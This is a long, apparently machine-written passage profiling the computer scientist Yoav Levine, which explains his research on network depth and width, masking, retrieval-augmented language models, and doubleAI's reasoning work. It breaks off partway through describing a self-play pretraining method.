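# Yoav Levine: his career and research, from deep learning theory at the Hebrew University to AI21 Labs and after

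## Education, posts and main collaborators

Yoav Levine is an Israeli computer scientist who studies how large language models work and what their limits are. He trained as a physicist, wrote his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem under Amnon Shashua, and was co-Chief Scientist of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that builds language models. He has been a senior lecturer in computer science at Tel Aviv University since 2025, according to his staff profile, *Dr. Yoav Levine*. He is also a co-founder of doubleAI, a company that Shashua runs. *The Israeli Breakthrough That May Change the World of AI* (Wullman, 2026), an article on the Hebrew news site ynet, describes a project he recently supervised at the university, in which a model learns only from sequences that a second model invents.

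A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Most current ones are transformers, which are stacks of layers built around self-attention, an operation that lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the size of the vector (the list of numbers) that each layer passes on. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict raw data, usually text gathered in bulk. Levine and his co-authors use "alignment" to mean making a model behave as its developers and users want.

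### From physics to a doctorate on deep learning

Levine completed bachelor's degrees in physics and electrical engineering at Tel Aviv University in 2014. As an undergraduate he did research at a US particle accelerator and in a laboratory for atomic-scale physics at the Weizmann Institute, where he came across topological phases of matter, states whose defining properties survive small local disturbances. He stayed at Weizmann for a master's degree in condensed matter theory, completing it in 2017. Yuval Oreg supervised him there, according to the Technion's lecture announcement *Theoretical and practical principles for designing, training, and deploying huge language models* (2023). The thesis led to a published paper analysing a scheme for realising topological phases.

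He then joined the deep learning theory group at the Hebrew University, supported by the Adams fellowship, which the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities awards to doctoral students. The academy's 2018–2019 profile, *Yoav Levine*, describes his topic as connecting deep learning and many-body physics through tensor networks. By then he had published three theoretical papers. Two used tools from quantum physics to explain the kinds of networks used for vision and speech, and the third showed that deep networks can represent strongly entangled quantum systems. His subject had shifted by the time he submitted his thesis, and the Hebrew University lists a title that combines many-body quantum physics with natural language processing.

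Tel Aviv University dates Levine's doctorate to 2022, while the Hebrew University lists 2023 as his year of graduation. He probably completed the work in 2022 and formally graduated the following year, since he is already "Dr. Levine" in the announcement for his Technion lecture of January 4, 2023. His thesis won the Blavatnik PhD Prize, which goes to the five best Israeli doctoral theses in computer science. He also held a Vatat fellowship for postdoctoral studies in data science.

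### AI21 Labs

Shashua founded AI21 Labs in 2017 with the entrepreneur Ori Goshen and Yoav Shoham, a Stanford emeritus professor (AI21 lists all three names on its own page). Shoham and Levine are easy to confuse because they share a first name and have written some papers together. Shoham gives many interviews about AI and its risks, and the views in them are his own.

Levine was working with AI21's researchers by 2019, midway through his doctorate. SenseBERT, from that year, describes a language model that learns to predict the senses of words as well as the words themselves. It is the earliest language paper in the bibliography *Yoav Levine*, and the papers before it are about network theory or quantum physics. By January 2023 he was AI21's co-Chief Scientist.

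Levine gave the Technion lecture under that title, and his description of the work gives a fair idea of what the job involved. Part of it was theory with a practical use, such as working out how many layers a transformer of a given size should have and how wide they should be. Another part aimed to make pretraining cheaper by exploiting regularities of language, such as word senses and common phrases. The job also included the commercial problem of using one huge model to serve many customers with different needs at the same time. Levine wrote that the theoretical framework had guided the design of Jurassic-1, AI21's model with 178 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), and of two models from elsewhere, DeepMind's Chinchilla and BigScience's Bloom.

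His departure is harder to date. In December 2024 the business daily Globes called him a former AI21 scientist in *Amnon Shashua's AA-I unveils new approach to AI*, so he left within two years of the Technion lecture. His papers with AI21 colleagues kept appearing in that period, including a 2024 benchmark for factual accuracy, with Shoham and Shashua among the co-authors, which the ACL Anthology lists under *Yoav Levine*. But a conference paper can appear long after the work is done, so it is weak evidence of where he worked by then.

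Orbach (2026), in the Hebrew article *After Layoffs of More Than 60% of the Employees*, reported that AI21 cut its staff from 180 to 70 in May 2026 and that by July Shashua had told the company he would leave it and its board. Levine had left well over a year before either event.

### AAI, now doubleAI

Levine's next company began as AAI, also written AA-I or Double AI. He founded it with Shashua, Shai Shalev-Shwartz (chief technology officer of Mobileye, Shashua's driving-technology company), Or Sharir, Noam Wies, Gal Beniamini and Nathan Linial. Globes dates the founding to August 2023. Calcalist's *Shashua's stealth AI startup raises hundreds of millions* dates it to late 2023, which fits better with Shashua's remark in September 2024 that he had started the company ten months earlier.

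Levine is a co-author of two of its papers. The first, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, is a theoretical argument about long chains of reasoning, and its credit line puts Levine under writing, methodology and supervision. It starts from a simple calculation. Suppose a solution takes k steps and step i goes wrong with probability εᵢ. If any wrong step ruins the result, and errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

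(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₖ) ≈ exp(−(ε₁ + … + εₖ)).

If every step has the same error rate ε, the probability that a chain of k steps is correct is about exp(−kε). At an error rate of one percent, a chain of 100 steps is correct about 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Logical deduction avoids this problem because its rules guarantee every step, but it only works in narrow domains such as theorem proving and games. For other problems, the paper proposes "System 3" reasoning, a name that follows psychologists' System 1 (instinct) and System 2 (reflection).

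The idea is to test each step while the problem is being solved. One component, the actor, proposes a set P of candidates for the next step. Each candidate is a small function that comes with a check on whether its output is correct. A second component, the critic, draws m sample inputs, runs every candidate on them and keeps only the candidates that pass every check. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs gets through all m checks with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−εm). Adding this up over all the candidates shows that

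m ≥ log(|P|/δ)/ε

samples are enough to keep the chance that any bad candidate survives below δ. This is the reasoning behind "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard framework in learning theory, and it gives the paper its name. For a whole chain of at most K steps, built up from the simplest operation, the requirement grows to 2K·log(|P|K/δ)/ε. With 1,000 candidates at each step, 100 steps, and one percent for both ε and δ, that comes to roughly 320,000 sample inputs. This is a lot of testing, but the amount rises only slightly faster than the number of steps, whereas the success rate of an untested chain falls exponentially.

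The method depends mostly on good checks. These are easy to get for many algorithmic problems, because a slow brute-force program can give the right answers for small cases, and verifying a solution is often much easier than finding one. The method also needs an "oracle" to confirm that the pieces would together solve the original problem if each were correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that good checks and such an oracle are hard to supply in poorly understood fields, and they report no experiments.

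The second paper, *FormulaOne* (Beniamini, Dor and colleagues, 2025), is a test bed of 120 hard programming problems about graphs (networks of points joined by edges), with 100 easier ones as a warm-up. Levine is one of its thirteen authors. In a typical problem, every point has a weight, and the task is to find the total weight of all subsets of points that contain no cycle of length four among themselves. The graphs are all "tree-like", so a program can work through them a few points at a time. For such graphs, a theorem by Bruno Courcelle guarantees an efficient solution to every problem expressible in a certain formal logic, and *FormulaOne* generates its problems from that logic. Each problem therefore has an efficient solution, but finding it can take many dependent steps. The paper works one out in full, which takes at least fifteen.

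The hard part is deciding what the program should store about the part of the graph it has already processed. Storing too little gives a wrong answer, and storing too much makes the program too slow. One of the easier problems involves connected sets of at least four points. Leading models tended to discard a partial set as soon as it looked disconnected, even though later points might have connected it. The researchers handled the routine parts, such as reading the input and traversing the graph, and left the models to write five short functions. They compared the programs' output with brute-force answers on small graphs, checked that the answer stayed the same when the graph was divided differently, and measured speed on large graphs.

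At launch in July 2025, the models did very badly. Beniamini and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 and o3-Pro, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy. o3 solved less than 1% of the main set, even with ten attempts per problem and worked examples in its input. The researchers conjectured that the obstacle was the depth of reasoning required, since the subject matter was well within what the models had trained on. AAI later put up a public leaderboard, *FormulaOne*, which divides the problems into Shallow, Deeper and Deepest tiers.

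The launch scores are a poor guide to current models, which are several generations newer. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, proved Valiant's conjecture, a question about the limits of computation that had been open since 1979, and wrote up the proof in 70 pages. Shashua told Globes that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used. According to the 2024 paper, a system with a fixed error rate could not get far from its prior experience on hard problems. Proofs of that length suggest that either error rates have dropped a great deal or current systems catch and repair their own mistakes. The paper's simple formula does not cover the second possibility, because it treats any wrong step as fatal.

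The company has moved from papers towards products. Globes puts its funding at more than $220 million and its valuation at $1 billion. In October 2026 it launched Maxwell, an AI model that rewrites a program's machine code while the program is running. Constantin (2026) explains in *doubleAI's Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs* that Maxwell formally proves that each change preserves the program's behaviour, and that a guard returns control to the original code if the conditions for a faster version stop holding. The PAC-reasoning paper addresses much the same concern, that an automated step should pass a check before anything else relies on it.

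Levine is still connected to doubleAI. A company photograph published with Constantin's article shows him among six co-founders, and in December 2026 Globes named him among the senior researchers who had joined Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz there. It is unclear how he divides his time between the company and the university.

### The people he has worked with

Levine has co-written nearly all of his papers, most consistently with Shashua. Shashua supervised Levine's doctorate, co-founded both companies Levine has worked for, and co-wrote the early quantum work, the transformer theory and the alignment papers. In August 2026, Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026) reported that Shashua had stepped down as chief executive of Mobileye to concentrate on doubleAI, where he is chief executive.

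Nadav Cohen, who was Shashua's doctoral student before Levine arrived, had used tensor methods to explain why depth helps networks that process images. Levine's first papers built on that work, including a 2018 study with Cohen on quantum entanglement and network design. Cohen has since joined the computer science faculty at Tel Aviv University, where Levine now also works.

Or Sharir worked with Levine on simulating quantum systems with deep networks and then on the depth of transformers. Like Levine, he worked at AI21 before helping to found AAI. After a postdoc at Caltech, he became an assistant professor at the Technion, where he writes on his page that he leads a lab on getting more out of limited data and computing power.

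Levine wrote much of his theory of transformers and of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input with no change to its weights, with Noam Wies. Wies had been an algorithm specialist at OrCam, another of Shashua's companies, and is now a co-founder of doubleAI. He also co-wrote the two papers on the limits of alignment, whose lead author, Yotam Wolf, worked on them with Shashua's circle at the Hebrew University.

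Levine wrote some of his later work with people outside this group. His entry in the ML Anthology includes a 2024 paper with the game theorists Kevin Leyton-Brown and Moshe Tennenholtz on testing whether language models make economically rational choices. It also includes a 2025 position paper in which he, Percy Liang of Stanford and others ask developers to report how much of a model's test material also appeared in its training data.

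## How a network's shape limits what it can express

Levine's doctoral papers develop one argument about how large the parts of a network should be. He and his co-authors took a measure that physicists use for entanglement between particles and applied it to the inputs of a neural network. They proved how this measure depends on the number of layers and their widths, and used the result to recommend how deep and wide to make a network. They started with networks for images and extended the work to transformers in 2020.

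### Separation rank and entanglement

When a function's inputs are divided into two groups, its separation rank is the smallest number of products needed to write it as a sum, where each product has one factor that depends only on the first group and one that depends only on the second. With x and y as the two groups, x·y has rank 1. The function x + y has rank 2, because it equals x·1 + 1·y and cannot be written as a single product g(x)·h(y). Since x + y is 0 when x and y are both 0, either g(0) or h(0) would have to be 0. The product would then be 0 whenever x = 0 or whenever y = 0, but x + y is not. The function (x + y)^n has rank n + 1, so polynomials of high degree can have high rank.

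If the function is a probability, rank 1 means that the two groups are statistically independent. A model limited to rank 1 could score each half of a sentence separately, but it could not detect whether the halves agree. A higher rank allows more complex dependence between the groups. Rank is a crude measure in one respect, because it ignores the size of the terms. For example, x + 0.001y has rank 2, just as x + y does.

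Physicists use the same count to measure the entanglement between two groups of particles. The state of N quantum particles, each with M possible local states, is a table of Mᴺ numbers, one for every joint configuration. A table like this, with many indices, is called a tensor. Physicists rearrange it as a matrix, with a row for each configuration of one group and a column for each configuration of the other. The rank of that matrix is the smallest number of products that add up to the state. A more common measure, entanglement entropy, also depends on the size of each product. It is zero for a single product and at most ln r for r products.

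The full table is too big to store for more than a few dozen particles, so physicists build it from small tables that share indices. They call this a tensor network and draw it as a graph, with a node for each small table and an edge for each shared index. If two tables share one index with r possible values, their combined matrix is the product of a matrix with r columns and a matrix with r rows, so its rank cannot exceed r. The edge therefore limits the entanglement between the particles on either side of it.

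### Layer widths in image networks

Levine, Yakira and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, used this cap to derive a design rule for convolutional networks, the usual choice for images at the time. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image and then merges neighbouring results, so later layers cover larger regions. A layer's width is the number of values, called channels, that it keeps for each position.

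The proofs concern a variant that merges neighbours by multiplying them and leaves out the usual non-linear functions. The output of this network is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and the weights fill a table of the same form as a quantum state. The network can be written as a tree-shaped tensor network, in which each edge carries as many values as the corresponding layer has channels.

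Two groups of image patches can be separated by cutting edges of the tree until no path joins them. Each way of doing this gives a product of the channel numbers on the cut edges, and the smallest such product is an upper bound on the rank for those two groups. Levine and colleagues also proved that almost every setting of the weights reaches this bound if the channel numbers are all powers of the same integer.

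Suppose a network has sixteen patches in a row and ten channels in every layer. Separating the left half from the right half takes a single cut near the top of the tree, so the rank is at most 10. If the two groups instead alternate patch by patch, the cut crosses eight edges near the bottom, one for each pair of neighbours, and the bound rises to 10⁸. Narrow late layers therefore limit the dependencies the network can model between distant regions, while narrow early layers limit those between neighbours. Extra channels are best placed in the early layers for images with small features, and in the late layers for images of faces, whose two sides mirror each other.

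The researchers tested this on ordinary convolutional networks, with the standard non-linear functions and merging. They placed handwritten digits at random positions on black images of 64 by 64 pixels, shrinking the digits to 8 by 8 for one task and enlarging them to 32 by 32 for another. On both tasks they compared two networks with the same number of parameters, one with its widest layers at the start and the other with its widest layers at the end. The network with wide early layers did better on small digits, and the other did better on large ones. The gap narrowed as both networks grew, so the rule matters most when parameters are scarce. These tasks also have one obvious length scale, which natural images usually lack.

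### Recurrent networks and quantum systems

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry their memory forward in a hidden state. *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks* (2017) measures that memory by the separation rank between the start of the sequence and its end. It proves that two layers can support a much higher rank than one, and offers a conjecture for more layers. Levine, Sharir, Alon Ziv and Shashua presented the result in the ICLR workshop track as *Benefits of depth for long-term memory of recurrent networks* (2018). Their proof applies to networks that multiply each input with the hidden state. A 2026 paper, *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, shows that adding layers also increases memory efficiently in standard recurrent networks.

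The argument can also run from deep learning to physics. In *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures*, Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks whose filters overlap, as they do in practice. Each intermediate result then feeds several later ones, which ordinary tensor networks cannot replicate directly. They proved that such networks can represent states with "volume-law" entanglement, which grows with the number of particles in a region and not just with the length of its boundary. With 20 layers and filters five positions wide, this holds for grids of up to about 100 by 100 particles. The number of parameters grows only as the square root of the number of particles, whereas the neural networks physicists were then using needed at least proportional growth. The theorem shows that a network can represent these states, but training might still fail to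 find the right weights.

The next paper, *Deep autoregressive models for the efficient variational simulation of many-body quantum systems* (Sharir, Levine and colleagues, 2019), was about training a network to find a system's lowest-energy state. The physicist Giuseppe Carleo worked on it with them. The usual method samples configurations by making small random changes one after another, which is slow and can get stuck. Their network instead generates the particles in sequence, each conditional on those before it, as a language model generates text, so every sample is independent. On a magnet with two equally likely orientations, the older sampler stayed in whichever one it started from, while the new one found both. On a harder 10-by-10 system, the network's energy error was about half that of the best comparable method. Both systems already had near-exact solutions from another technique,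 so the experiments tested accuracy and did not produce new physics. Physicists have continued with this approach, and *Entanglement and optimization within autoregressive neural quantum states* (2025) cites the paper.

### Depth and width in transformers

By 2020 the largest transformers had grown mostly in width. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as Google's BERT-large, but only four times as many layers. An experiment by Jared Kaplan and colleagues appeared to justify this. They found that beyond six layers, performance depended on the total number of parameters and hardly at all on the network's shape.

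One explanation would be that self-attention gains little from stacking. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, argued almost the opposite: stacked layers combine inputs so quickly that they soon use up the capacity of the network's width. (The paper's conference title was *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention*.)

A self-attention layer compares the vector at one position with the vector at another, and uses the result to scale what it copies from the second. In the simplified form used in the proofs, the layer multiplies three input vectors together. The next layer multiplies three of the results, so L layers produce a polynomial of degree 3ᴸ. Such a product can combine (3ᴸ − 1)/2 positions, which is 1 for one layer, 13 for three and 29,524 for ten. But each vector has only d entries, where d is the width, and this limits the number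 of distinct products.

The theorem makes the trade-off exact. Let H be the number of attention heads, the parallel copies of the operation within a layer, and let sep be the separation rank when the positions are divided into two equal groups. If L < log₃ d, then

3^(L−2) · (log₃(d − H) + 2 − log₃ 2 − L) ≤ log₃ sep ≤ ½(3^L − 1) · log₃(d + H).

If L > log₃ d, then, apart from smaller corrections,

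½·d·L ≤ log₃ sep ≤ 2·d·L.

Below the threshold, each extra layer roughly triples the logarithm of the rank, and a shallower network could match that rank only if its width grew double-exponentially. Above the threshold, each extra layer adds to the logarithm an amount proportional to the width, and a shallower network can reach a higher rank with only a polynomial increase in width. Levine and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that the shallower network could also compute the same function. For a width of 729, which is 3⁶, the threshold is six layers. The bounds hold for almost all weights and for every equal division of the positions. Convolutional networks, by contrast, favour dependencies between neighbouring positions.

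The proofs leave out several parts of a real transformer: the softmax (which turns attention scores into proportions), the normalisation of each layer's output, and the non-linear function between attention steps. To justify this, Levine and colleagues point to a model that performs all its attention steps before the other operations. It predicted text almost as well as a standard transformer, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.82 against 18.63. This is good evidence that attention does most of the mixing, but the cap still cannot apply literally to real transformers. Softmax uses exponentials, and a function such as e^(xy) is not a finite sum of products, so its separation rank is infinite. The case for a cap in real transformers therefore depends on experiments.

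For those experiments the researchers trained ordinary, unsimplified transformers on Wikipedia, books and web text. The models had between 6 and 48 layers and between one million and 600 million parameters. Between two models with equal parameter counts, the deeper one had no advantage at small sizes but did better once both were large enough. At the smallest sizes the deeper model did worse, which the theory had not predicted, so a network can be too deep for its size as well as too shallow.

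For six depths, from 6 to 36 layers, they estimated the width at which a model began to lose to the next deeper one. The theory predicts that this width grows exponentially with depth, and the points fit a line very closely (R² = 0.998):

ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555·L.

The best width thus grows by about 5.7% with each extra layer, doubling every 12 or 13 layers. A standard transformer has about N = 12·L·d² parameters, not counting those that encode its vocabulary. Combining the two equations gives the best depth and width for any parameter count.

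GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. By the formula, 96 layers would need a width of about 32,000 and more than a trillion parameters, while a width of 12,288 supports about 79 layers. GPT-3 was therefore too deep for its size, although its smaller siblings were too shallow, as the figures from Levine and colleagues show:

| Model | Parameters | Layers and width as trained | Layers and width by the fit |
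|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 12 × 768 | 23 × 555 |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 42 × 1,550 |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 40 × 5,140 | 60 × 4,200 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 80 × 13,500 |
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | – | 95 × 30,100 |

The advice to widen networks also suits the hardware, because processors can split the work within a layer but have to compute the layers in order.

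The numbers in this rule come from the experiments, not the theorem. For a 12-layer network, the theorem puts the threshold at a width of 3¹², or 531,441, whereas the trained models crossed over at about 300. The relation is exponential, as the theory predicted, but the measured growth rate is about twenty times smaller than the theorem's. GPT-3 is almost 300 times larger than the biggest model in the experiments. The researchers give an uncertainty of about 20% for the best model size at 100 layers, but that assumes the fitted line stays straight far beyond the data. The formula also does not show how much a model loses by having the wrong shape, which may be very little.

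The formula is also limited as a guide to current models because it assumes that every parameter is used to process every piece of text. In mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now use, each layer uses only some of its parameters for each piece, so a model can have a trillion parameters with a width far below 30,000. Levine and colleagues mention an early model of this kind as a way around the limits they found without much extra computation.

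In his Technion abstract, Levine credited this line of work with guiding Jurassic-1, Chinchilla and Bloom. At Jurassic-1's size, the formula gives about 81 layers and a width of about 13,500, which is shallower and wider than GPT-3. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, it gives about 73 layers and a width of 8,900. The influence is most plausible for Jurassic-1, AI21's own model. For the other two, the abstract gives only his own account, and "guided" could mean anything from adopting the formula to consulting it. The formula takes the number of parameters as given, so it could have helped choose a model's shape but not its size.

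### When the vocabulary is too small

The rule did not explain why transformers for images and mathematics seemed to work best with a depth-to-width ratio about ten times that of language models. In *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021), Wies, Levine and colleagues traced the difference to vocabulary size rather than to a need for deeper processing. A transformer turns each input symbol into a vector of length d by looking it up in a table. With only V symbols, those vectors span at most V independent directions, however long they are. If r is the number of independent directions, the logarithm of the separation rank grows as L·min(r, d), so width beyond r adds almost nothing and adding layers helps more. An image model may have only 256 symbols, one for each level of brightness, while language models usually have tens of thousands.

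To separate the two explanations, Wies and colleagues trained models on text with vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000 symbols. With smaller vocabularies, 48-layer models overtook 24-layer ones at smaller widths. But a small vocabulary also breaks text into more pieces, so a model sees less of it at a time, which could have caused the same effect. To rule this out, they kept 2,000 symbols and restricted the embedding table to 500 independent directions. The deeper model then pulled ahead when the shallower one reached a width of 504, almost exactly as the theory predicted. This is stronger support than the earlier depth experiments provide, because the theory predicted a specific width. The result is also consistent with the 2020 formula, which was based on crossover widths below the 2,000 symbols those models used.

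A similar bottleneck can arise inside a network. Google's T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, expanded its vectors to about 16,000 entries within each attention step and then compressed them back to about 1,000. Wies and colleagues estimated from smaller models with the same proportions that a model with a standard shape could have matched it with about 6 billion parameters. A revised version, T5.1.1, uses vectors of about 4,000 entries and doesn't have this bottleneck.

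## What a model learns from and what it reads

The research on network shape took the training text as given. At AI21 Labs, Levine and his co-authors also changed the text a model learns from during pretraining and the text it reads when someone uses it. His recent project at Tel Aviv University uses no natural data.

### Hiding phrases instead of single words

To train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, Google's developers split text into tokens (words or parts of words), hid 15% of them at random, and had the network predict the hidden tokens from those on either side. *SenseBERT* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2019) added the task of predicting which of 45 broad categories of meaning, such as food or animal, a hidden word belongs to. This improved the network's score on a test of word meanings in context.

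Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020), in *PMI-Masking*, argued that many of the blanks BERT was trained to fill in were too easy. BERT splits a rare word such as "eigenvalue" into four tokens: "e", "igen", "val" and "ue". If only "igen" is hidden, the model can fill it in from the other three tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence. To learn how the word relates to a sentence about matrices, the model has to predict all four tokens together. BERT's training hides each token independently with a probability of 15%, so it hides all four only about once in 2,000 times.

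The researchers measured the effect by shrinking BERT's vocabulary from 30,000 tokens to 2,000, which raised the average word's length from 1.08 tokens to 2.06. When they hid tokens at random, the score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, fell from 79.3 to 72.8. When they always hid whole words, it fell only from 79.7 to 77.6. Less text fit in the model's input with the smaller vocabulary, but this was equally true for both methods, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

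With its normal vocabulary BERT splits few words, but common phrases offer the same shortcut, and there are millions of them. To find these phrases, Levine and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w₁w₂) = log [ p(w₁w₂) / (p(w₁) · p(w₂)) ].

Suppose two words each have probability 0.001. If they were independent, the pair would have probability 0.000001. If its actual probability is 0.0001, the pair is a hundred times as common as expected by chance, and its PMI is ln 100, or about 4.6. In the training text, "boolean algebra" ranks far higher by PMI than "book is", even though it appears only 849 times and "book is" appears 34,772 times.

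Longer phrases need a more careful formula. Suppose an unrelated word with probability 0.01 happens to follow the pair. The three-word sequence has probability 0.000001, still a hundred times what three independent words would give, although the third word adds nothing. For this reason the obvious extension of PMI ranks "Kuala Lumpur is" well above "editor in chief". Levine and colleagues instead consider every way of cutting a phrase into shorter pieces and keep the lowest score:

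PMIₙ(w₁…wₙ) = min over all cuts of log [ p(w₁…wₙ) / product of the pieces' probabilities ].

In the example, cutting off the third word gives a ratio of 1 and a score of 0. This formula moves "editor in chief" up from about 210,000th place among three-word sequences to 33,000th, and moves "Kuala Lumpur is" down from 43,000th to 1.6 millionth.

The researchers listed the 800,000 highest-ranking phrases of two to five words, which covered about half of the tokens in the training text. They hid each chosen phrase as a unit, keeping the hidden share at 15% of tokens. The best earlier method, which hides random stretches of text, needed about twice as many training steps to reach the same SQuAD score. After a million steps, the new method scored 68.4% on RACE, a set of English exam questions, compared with 66.9% for the earlier one.

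The speedup depends on having enough text. When the researchers trained for 2.4 million steps on the same 16 gigabytes, the random-stretch method largely caught up with phrase masking on SQuAD. After they added 38 gigabytes of web text, phrase masking was again twice as fast and kept improving. The resulting model scored 73.2% on RACE, about the same as RoBERTa, a comparable model from Facebook that had trained on three times as much text and over six times as many examples.

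Models trained this way were much worse at filling in single tokens, with a perplexity of 21.85 against 2.96 for ordinary masking, roughly like choosing among 22 equally likely options instead of three. This supports the paper's diagnosis, since ordinary masking had trained models to do very well on a task that mattered little for reading comprehension. Levine and his co-authors expected fill-in-the-blank models to grow past 100 billion parameters, as GPT-3 had. Most large models since then have learned to predict the next token instead, so the method does not apply to them directly.

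### One frozen model for many uses

To serve many customers with one model, AI21 needed an alternative to fine-tuning, the usual practice of training a model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning tends to make a model worse at other tasks, and adding a task later may require retraining on all of them. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models*, Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues (2022) proposed leaving the large model's weights unchanged, or frozen, and training small components around it.

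One such component reads each input and gives the frozen model a prompt made of 400 vectors instead of words. With these prompts, a frozen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 61.9 across a large collection of language tasks. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same collection, averaged 61.6. Although the averages were close, the frozen model was well ahead at judging sentiment and behind at summarising.

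Levine and colleagues also ran a frozen model twice on each question, using a small trained network to pass the result of the first run into the second. This raised its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 21.6% to 26.0% without any documents to consult. They pointed out that a provider could run the model a second time only on questions that needed it, which costs much less than training a larger model.

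In the paper's third method, a search system fetched 100 passages from Wikipedia, and a small trained model picked the 17 or so that would fit into the frozen model's input. A frozen model with 17 billion parameters then answered 53.7% of Natural Questions correctly, as many as a strong fine-tuned system. Both the small model and the prompt still had to be trained on about 80,000 questions.

### Adding documents to the input

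Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, studied how much a language model could gain from documents without further training. Ori Ram and Levine contributed equally. Their method uses the last 32 tokens of the text so far as a search query. BM25, a standard search formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query, finds the best match in a collection of 100-word passages. The program puts that passage in front of the text, and the model predicts the next four tokens. The program then searches again with the updated text and replaces the passage. Because the model's weights don't change, the method also works with models that customers can reach only over the internet.

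The researchers tested how well models predicted text from Wikipedia articles, news, scientific papers, programming questions and court opinions. For the Wikipedia test, they removed the test articles from the search collection so that the model could not look up the text it had to predict. BM25 did better than three neural search systems, and searching more often improved prediction. Across the five collections, retrieval helped GPT-2 models about as much as doubling or tripling their size. OPT, a family of models from Meta, gained even more, with the 6.7-billion-parameter version using retrieval matching the 66-billion-parameter version without it.

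The benefit shrank for stronger models, as their perplexity on the Wikipedia test shows:

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (110 million parameters) | 37.5 | 29.6 | 21% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 20.0 | 16.6 | 17% |
| LLaMA-7B | 9.9 | 8.8 | 11% |
| LLaMA-13B | 8.5 | 7.6 | 11% |
| LLaMA-33B | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3% |

Part of the reason may be that LLaMA had already trained on Wikipedia, while GPT-2 had not. The results were different for questions about specific facts. With two retrieved documents, LLaMA-13B's score on Natural Questions rose from 12.0% to 31.0%, and LLaMA-33B's from 13.7% to 32.3%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, LLaMA-13B went from 54.8% to 60.1%. A large model may predict ordinary prose well but not know a particular date or name, which a document can supply. The Natural Questions scores are still far below the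 53.7% that the 2022 system reached. The models and search systems differ, but the gap suggests that training the components around a frozen model still helps considerably.

Retrieval only helps if the search finds a useful passage. BM25 ranks passages by matching words, with little regard to meaning, and its first choice was often not the best of its top 16. Ram and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the 16, which lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 16.6 to 15.4, still short of what a perfect choice would have achieved. Frequent searching also takes a lot of computation. Each new passage changes the start of the input, so the language model has to reprocess the text that follows. At one search every four tokens, a 1,000-token answer takes 250 rounds of searching and reprocessing.

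A relevant document does not guarantee a true answer either. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, including Levine, introduced a test called FACTOR in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023). It gives a model one true sentence and three slightly altered false ones, and checks whether the model assigns the true one the highest probability. The best model scored 58% on sentences from Wikipedia, where guessing would score 25%. Retrieval raised the score of every model they tried it on, but by proportionally less than it improved perplexity. Better prediction is therefore an unreliable sign of greater accuracy. Two models had nearly equal perplexity, but when they wrote freely, 39% of one model's relevant claims were true and only 25% of the other's.

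A stored document cannot answer questions that need a calculation or a live database. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), which has 17 authors including Levine, describes a router that sends each request either to a language model or to a tool such as a calculator.

A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, divided long inputs into sections. A frozen model processes each section separately and draws on all of them only when it processes the final question. With three sections, Jurassic-1 models gained 7.4 to 8.7 percentage points on classification tasks with more than six categories. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*, replied that the evaluation had left out a simple and strong alternative, a weighted sum of separate predictions,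 and that the method made step-by-step reasoning worse.

AI21 also tested language models on the public with *Human or Not?* (2023), an online game in which players chatted with a stranger and guessed whether it was a person or a machine. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month, and they guessed correctly 73% of the time when the stranger was human.

### Training without natural data

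All of these methods start from a model trained on human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues tried to train a model without any human text. Levine is the last author, and the work was part of Kfir Dolev's postdoctoral research with him.

The method uses two small transformers that both start with random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs. Each program is run to produce a string of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the other network, the learner, is trained to predict the next byte. The programming language has only a few simple instructions, but in principle it can express any computation. Every program the generator can write will run, so there are no syntax errors. The training mix also includes old programs and altered copies of successful ones.

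The hard part is deciding which programs deserve a reward. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because random bytes are very hard to predict and there is nothing in them to learn. The researchers instead reward the generator for programs that fit what the learner has recently been learning. For each output they calculate

reward = |g · P(θ_half − θ_now)|.

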